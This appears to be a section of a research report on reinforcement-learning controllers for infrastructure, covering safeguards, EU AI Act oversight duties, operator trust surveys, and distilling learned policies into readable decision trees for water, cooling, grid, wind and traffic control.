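DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30% and said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The networks predicted the effects of actions rather than storing a policy, but the same safeguards could work for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Vendors still use this approach. In *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, Smolaks (2025) describes Vigilent, an American company that has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008. Vigilent says its product has never caused an outage, and credits safeguards that switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem.

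Full cooling is a convenient fallback because it keeps the computers safe, although it wastes energy. A water tank has no equivalent, since a pump that runs continuously will eventually make it overflow, so its fallback has to be another working controller, such as the original rules.

The 2025 test in Indiana is a more recent example that does involve reinforcement learning, though the learned controller operated the heat pump only indirectly. It chose how much electricity the system should use, software converted that choice into a thermostat setting, and the conventional equipment carried out the work. The conversion had to be precise because large jumps in the setting would have turned on an inefficient backup heater.

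Some companies add a human check. At QCoefficient, software optimises a building's temperature settings once a day, and the building's operator can review the plan before it takes effect. The software uses predictive control rather than reinforcement learning, but the company's chief executive reports that the review builds trust. The review is practical because a building warms and cools slowly, whereas a traffic light changes too often for a person to approve each change.

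These safeguards reduce the need for trust, but they add to the other obstacles. The water company would have to maintain a learned policy, a checking program and the original rules, and train its staff to use all three. If operators rarely ran the pump by hand, they might also lose the skill needed in an emergency.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI. One high-risk category is AI intended as a safety component in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The category does not cover every controller in those sectors. AI that monitors water pressure to protect the network would probably qualify. A policy that only schedules pumping for hours when electricity is cheap might not, and an ordinary office thermostat is unlikely to.

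For high-risk systems, three duties matter most to operators:

- **Human oversight:** The supplier must design the system so that people can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign this work to people with suitable training and authority.
- **Instructions for use:** The supplier must explain the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and maintenance needs.
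- **Logging:** The system must record events automatically, and the organisation must generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

These duties require documentation and control, but they don't require rule-based control or a policy that people can read in full. A neural network with good instructions, reliable logs and a working override could comply. For infrastructure, the supplier can usually assess compliance itself, without an outside certification body.

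However, the Act favours handwritten rules, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that follow rules written solely by people. The tank's two rules would therefore be exempt from these duties, and a company could keep the rules just to avoid the paperwork. A decision tree learned by an algorithm might not be exempt, however short, because no person wrote its rules.

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the Act cannot explain why organisations have kept rules until now. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts.

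### What stakeholders say themselves

Researchers often describe operators' distrust without having asked any operators. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, write that operators "may be hesitant" to use controllers they cannot understand. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) is more definite, presenting trust as one of two main barriers, alongside the difficulty of connecting different systems. Both papers, like the one by Ault and colleagues, propose a way to make control easier to understand, so the researchers have a reason to emphasise distrust, though their view of operators may still be correct.

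People in the buildings industry tend to cite money first when they give their own reasons. *Decision making about increased building automation* (Lane, Selhammer and colleagues, 2025) reports an April 2022 survey of 34 Swedish professionals. The 11 who made investment decisions ranked poor profitability as the greatest barrier, hidden costs second, and credibility and trust third. The nine who used the systems ranked lack of capital first and credibility and trust in the middle. The sample is tiny, and the questions concerned building automation in general. If trust ranks third even for conventional automation, it cannot be a problem only for learned policies.

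Some of the distrust people do express is directed at vendors. At the 2023 workshop, QCoefficient's chief executive said that earlier companies had "poisoned the well" by promising to optimise buildings and failing to deliver. A vendor selling a better set of rules would face the same suspicion. In HPAC Engineering's trade-press discussion *Are We Ready for Buildings That Think for Themselves?*, one panellist said that owners still resist AI, but his solution was to show them the return on investment.

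Other surveys suggest less resistance. Johnson Controls, which sells building systems, reports that 67% of facilities teams already use AI, most often to save energy. But a team could count software that only analyses energy bills, so this figure is weak evidence of how many teams use learned policies.

The clearest evidence of reluctance comes from data centres. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked owners and operators which decisions they would allow AI to make if it were adequately trained. The question is about permission and largely leaves out cost.

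| Task | Would allow AI, 2025 (630 people) | Would allow AI, 2026 (613 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Changing equipment configurations | 14% | 16% |
| None of the listed tasks | 6% | 9% |

More than twice as many people would let AI analyse data as would let it control equipment, even though the 2026 report describes that control as limited to preset ranges. Fixed limits alone evidently do not persuade most operators. The fall from 35% to 31% is less informative, because a difference that small between two samples of about 600 could be due to chance.

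Smolaks, writing for the same institute, lists common objections to AI in facilities, including loss of control, little insight into how the system reaches decisions, and no clear accountability for the results. These match the reasons researchers usually give for preferring rules, but he does not report how many operators raised each objection.

Many stakeholders have said directly that they do not want AI to control equipment, but the claim that they prefer rules because they can read them is mostly researchers' inference. The data-centre survey did not specify the type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many answers reflected reports about consumer chatbots. The question about AI changing cooling settings also did not cover whether operators would let a new rule-based controller change them.

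## Turning learned policies into rules

The distilled decision trees described so far explained a learned policy while the neural network remained the controller. A water company could instead switch the network off and run the pump with the tree. The operator would then be reading the controller itself, so Rudin's objection that an explanation must sometimes misdescribe its model would no longer apply. However, the pump might perform worse, because the tree only approximates the network.

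### Letting the tree take over

The obvious way to distil the pump's policy is to run it in simulation, record each state with the action it chose, and fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. Standard software builds the tree one test at a time, picking whichever test best separates the "on" records from the "off" ones.

A tree built this way can fail badly when it controls the pump. Suppose that on afternoons when electricity is expensive, the learned policy lets the level sink to 1.5 m, then starts the pump and keeps it running. Among the records where electricity is expensive and the pump is off, the policy starts the pump in only one a day, at 1.5 m. The tree might therefore learn to leave a stopped pump off whenever electricity is expensive. It would differ from the policy on just one of the day's 96 recorded decisions, but if it controlled the pump, that one error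 would let the level sink to 1.3 m and then 1.1 m. The learned policy never let the water get so low, so the records contain no example of what to do there.

The remedy is to let the tree make its mistakes in the simulation and then add the right answers to the records:

1. Run the learned policy and record each state and action.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Let the tree run the pump, and record the states it reaches, such as 1.1 m on an expensive afternoon.
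4. Look up what the learned policy would do in each of those states. At 1.1 m, it would start the pump.
5. Add these answers to the earlier records, fit a new tree and return to step 3.

After several rounds, the engineers keep the tree that performed best. This procedure, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), which used it to steer a car in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros.* A neural network is a convenient teacher because it immediately gives an action for any state, but that action may be poor in states that were rare in its training.

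DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some matter far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addressed this with a method called VIPER, which gives each recorded state s the weight

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated return if the controller takes action a now and follows the learned policy afterwards. V(s) is the return from following the learned policy throughout. The "min" selects the worst available action, so the weight is the return lost by taking that action in state s instead of following the policy.

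In the earlier example of a tank at 1.6 m just before the morning peak, the estimates were −50 for pumping and −450 for waiting, so the weight is 400. At 3 m on a quiet night, they were −50 and −52, so the weight is 2. Before fitting each tree, VIPER draws a new training set from the records, choosing each record with probability proportional to its weight. It therefore draws the dangerous morning 200 times as often as the quiet night, so the fitted tree uses more of its limited number of tests on cases like that morning.

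VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes (tests and leaves together), they scored perfectly in two versions of *Pong* and in cart-pole, the pole-balancing task. A tree of that size still takes a person a long time to read, but a program can check it. Bastani and colleagues used one to try to prove that the tree for the simpler version of *Pong* would never lose. The program found a ball that the tree would miss, despite the tree's perfect score. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem.

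Distillation has limits that better weighting does not remove. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not balance size and performance as well as possible. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that can only approximate the learned policy poorly will also perform poorly.

### When 95% agreement is not enough

Researchers usually report a distilled policy's fidelity, meaning how often it chooses the same action as the original.

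Suppose a simulation of the tank includes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are routine and 50 are emergencies. As in the example above, a wrong action costs 2 points in a routine state and 400 in an emergency. A controller that got everything wrong would lose 21,900 points. Three imaginary trees make different mistakes:

| Mistakes | Fidelity | Points lost | Share of the possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
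| All 50 emergencies | 95% | 20,000 | 91% |
| 50 routine decisions | 95% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 500 routine decisions | 50% | 1,000 | 5% |

The tree that is wrong in every emergency has 95% fidelity but loses nearly all the benefit of good control, while the tree that is wrong half the time loses very little. The losses can be added up this way because Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum equals the tree's total shortfall, provided the states are those the tree reaches when it is in control.

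In one constructed extreme case, two imitators copy a learned policy. The first differs from the policy in a share of steps that shrinks as the task gets longer, yet it gets no reward, while the second differs in a substantial share of steps and gets almost the maximum reward.

### Wind, traffic, grids and cooling

Recent distillation results for infrastructure all come from simulations, although some use real data.

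A wind farm sells its forecast output a day ahead, then pays or receives an "imbalance price" for any difference between its schedule and what it delivers. Cutting output can be profitable when the grid has a surplus, but the operator learns the final price only after each 15-minute period ends. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained and distilled a policy for controlling output under these conditions. They used Belgian data from January 2022 to June 2023 and tested the controllers on the following six months, with measurements from Norther, a 370 MW offshore wind farm. They did not run the controllers on the farm.

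| Controller | What there is to read | Cut in imbalance costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price threshold | 2 price limits | 54% |
| Distilled tree, two tests deep | up to 4 leaves | 62% |
| Distilled tree, three tests deep | up to 8 leaves | 77% |
| Distilled additive model, designed with expert input | 1 curve and 6 heat maps | 82% |
| Distilled additive model, full version | 5 curves and 10 heat maps | 89% |
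| Learned policy | a network with two hidden layers of 256 units | 93% |

The price-threshold controller is a common type in the industry. It cuts output to the minimum when the latest price estimate is below −€186 per megawatt-hour, produces as much as the wind allows when it is above €230, and otherwise keeps to the schedule. The additive models add up separate contributions, each depending on one or two inputs, instead of using if-then rules. A reader can view each contribution as a curve or a heat map and see how much it moved the output.

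Bruninx and colleagues also gave more weight to actions that earned more than the price-threshold controller did. This reduced the expert-designed model's costs by a further 8%, but the model still accounted for 57% of the variation in the learned policy's actions, the same as without the weighting.

*Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distills learned policies into short scoring formulas. At each step, the signals switch to the set of green lights with the highest score. A language model proposes formulas, and a program filters out invalid ones. The method selects among the rest based on how often they match the learned policy and how well traffic flows when they control the signals.

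The best-known result comes from one simulated junction, based on Hangzhou, China. The average travel time was 84.04 (presumably seconds) with the new formula, 86.01 with the learned policy and 103.98 with MaxPressure, a classic rule that favours directions with long queues before the junction and short ones beyond it. The formula uses the same idea, but adds a bonus for the most congested direction, a small bonus for keeping the current lights, and a fixed adjustment for each set of lights.

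Results were mixed across 35 combinations of road network and traffic flow, and they confirm that fidelity is a poor guide to performance. The formulas with the highest fidelity, 84%, imitated a neural network that could only keep the current lights or switch to the next set. Their travel times were on average 18% longer than the network's, partly because switching errors accumulated. When Xie and colleagues let formulas based on the same type of network choose any set of lights, fidelity fell to 48%, but travel times were 23% shorter than the network's. In a separate test, selecting formulas for fidelity alone raised average fidelity from 64% to 68%, but travel times went from 8% shorter to 14% longer.

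Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a neural-network policy into a decision tree. The policy reroutes power in a simulated grid of 14 substations by changing connections within them. They recorded the policy only when at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, so that quiet periods would not dominate the records. The tree had 100 leaves and agreed with the neural network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. The tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, compared with 37 for the neural network and 3 for an agent that did nothing.

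An imitator can outperform its teacher if the teacher is flawed. Here, the network was only partly trained and still chose some actions at random, while the tree always chose the same action in the same state. The tree mostly tested which connections were in place, whereas the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. The tree is a readable controller, but it would therefore be a misleading explanation of the network. The tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit in one episode that it completed, so Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding safety checks and a conservative fallback.

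The cooling study comes closest to directly comparing extracted rules with rules that professionals use. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, simulated a five-zone office in Turin. A learned policy set the chilled-water temperature, a valve and an air damper every half hour. The researchers distilled the policy into three trees with a total of 22 rules, then compared both the policy and the trees with Guideline 36 and ASHRAE's older 2006 sequences.

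| Controller | Electricity in July | Temperature violations |
|---|---|---|
| ASHRAE 2006 sequences | 1,179 kWh | 9.9 °C |
| ASHRAE Guideline 36 | 1,146 kWh | 14.8 °C |
| Learned policy | 938 kWh | 0.6 °C |
| 22 extracted rules | 967 kWh | 4.1 °C |

The extracted rules used 3% more electricity than the learned policy and 16% less than ASHRAE's Guideline 36 sequences. However, the test favoured the rules, because it covered the same simulated July in which the network had trained and gave them perfect forecasts of the outdoor temperature up to four hours ahead. The ASHRAE sequences are general standards for many buildings and all seasons, so a fairer comparison would include a different summer and ordinary weather forecasts.

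Razzano and colleagues fitted their trees only to data recorded while the learned policy controlled the building, without the later rounds of DAgger. One of the seven rules for water temperature then never applied during the test, because the building never met the rule's conditions once the trees controlled it. This did little harm here, but it shows that a distilled policy can reach different states from the ones it learned from.

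### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin argues that readable models often perform as well as black boxes. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), she and her co-author doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and advise always trying to build a readable model that is just as accurate. They were writing about predictive models, such as one that estimated air quality during the 2018 California wildfires. Control is harder because a controller's errors affect the states it has to handle next.

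The junction and small-grid results fit her claim, since the readable policy did better than the network in both, though the grid result is partly due to a weak teacher. In the wind-farm and cooling studies, the readable policies did modestly worse. The expert-designed wind model kept about 88% of the learned policy's savings, and the cooling rules kept 86% of the learned policy's electricity savings over Guideline 36. In the wind-farm study, performance also fell as the policy became easier to read, from the full additive model down to the smallest tree.

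Distillation worked much less well for a building battery. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026) used data from a research campus in Germany to train a policy for charging and discharging a battery. The policy gained 568.49 over the existing control (in euros, according to the paper's charts), while the tree distilled from it gained only 29.34, about 5% as much. Butt and colleagues conclude that such trees cannot replace the learned policy.

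Some of that loss may come from how they built the tree. The learned policy could choose any current from −60 to +60 amps, but the tree could only charge, discharge or do nothing. The tree was also at most five tests deep. A tree with a finer choice of currents, trained on the states it reached itself, might have kept more of the gain.

A poor distilled tree therefore doesn't refute Rudin, because another method might produce a better readable policy. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, trains trees directly by reinforcement learning, with at most 16 leaves each, and compares them with neural networks to measure how much readability reduces performance. A good distilled tree supports her claim for that task, but an engineer can't know in advance whether a new task will resemble the junction or the battery.

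Experts can also write competitive policies without distillation. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, improved a rule-based agent from a 2020 competition to run a simulated grid. They made it prefer actions that would keep the grid stable even if a line failed, and return to the original connections when conditions were calm. It scored 27% higher than the original agent and about as well as a learned agent, although the learned agent needed less computing time. The learned agent had started by imitating a rule-based one, which is the reverse of distilling a network into rules.

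Still, this result is better evidence about expertise than about readability. When a line is close to overload, the rule-based agent simulates many possible actions and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load. An operator could easily understand this principle but could not work out the chosen action by hand, because that requires running the simulations.

More recent grid research doesn't produce a clear winner either. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) note that expert systems without reinforcement learning have taken several top-three places in these competitions. In their tests on a 14-substation grid, a learned agent that searches ahead kept the grid running for 98.43% of the maximum time on average, compared with 91.80% for a strong learned agent without that search. Both agents used some rules written by people,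 and Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough.

### Whether people trust distilled rules

Researchers who distil infrastructure policies usually say they do so because people will not trust or deploy a black box, but they have hardly tested whether distillation solves that problem. Bruninx and colleagues used expert input to decide which effects to keep in the wind-farm model, then measured only its fit and costs. Razzano and colleagues argue that extracted rules are easier for professionals to trust, but they measured electricity and temperature rather than trust. Xie and colleagues include readability among their research questions and assess it by interpreting one formula themselves. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend the single tree for operators based on its size and simulated performance.

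Butt and colleagues conclude that their approach increases trust, although they write that testing with people was "beyond the scope of this work". The experiments that did involve readers give little reason to assume this, since a clearer format helped people predict what a simulated car would do but did not make them trust it more.

Reading a rule can raise new doubts. Two of the cooling rules have the same conditions except for the outdoor temperature four hours ahead. If it will be above 23 °C, the chilled water is set to 12.5 °C, and if it will be 23 °C or lower, the water is set to 11 °C. An engineer would probably expect the opposite, because the conventional controllers in the same study make the water colder when it is hot outside. There may be a good reason that isn't included in the rules, such as the need to cool the building early in the morning.

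The wind-farm model has a similar oddity, cutting output more sharply at prices between −€150 and −€200 than at lower prices. Bruninx and colleagues found that the final price was more likely to be negative in that range, and suggest that other companies' price-threshold controllers might be the cause. They could notice the oddity because the model was readable, but they needed a separate investigation to reach even this tentative explanation.

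Such surprises are less likely with rules that operators wrote. Someone who chose 2 m as the pump's starting level may remember that the fire service needs a reserve, and will know to raise the level if a new factory opens. A distilled rule can contain an equally clear threshold that nobody chose for a reason. One cooling rule applies when a damper is more than 68% open, a number that came from fitting a decision tree to data from one simulated July. An operator can read and apply the rule, but nobody can say why the threshold is not 65% or how it should change after a renovation.

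The contrast is less sharp in practice, because many operators did not write the rules they use. A building manager who runs Guideline 36 is also reading someone else's rules, though a professional society published them. Trust in those rules may depend on the society's reputation and on years of ordinary use, and a newly extracted decision tree has neither.

When distillation works as intended, it also preserves the learned policy's behaviour. If operators distrust the pump's network because it lets the tank sink to 1.5 m on expensive afternoons, an accurate tree will also let it sink that low. The Hanabi players and the air traffic instructors responded to whether they recognised an agent's moves. Such people might respond better to a distilled policy if experts first changed the parts they could not justify, as the wind-farm researchers did with some loss of performance.

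Letting operators edit the rules could also help, as letting people adjust forecasts did in the 2018 study of algorithm aversion. But an edited tree is a new policy, so even if an operator raises only one threshold, engineers have to test the tree again before relying on its earlier results.

An experiment could separate the effects of readability and authorship on trust by giving every operator the same pump rules. Researchers would tell one group that colleagues wrote the rules and another that an algorithm extracted them from a neural network. A third group would edit the extracted rules before using them. If the first group trusted the rules more than the second group did, readability could not explain the difference, because both groups would have read the same rules.
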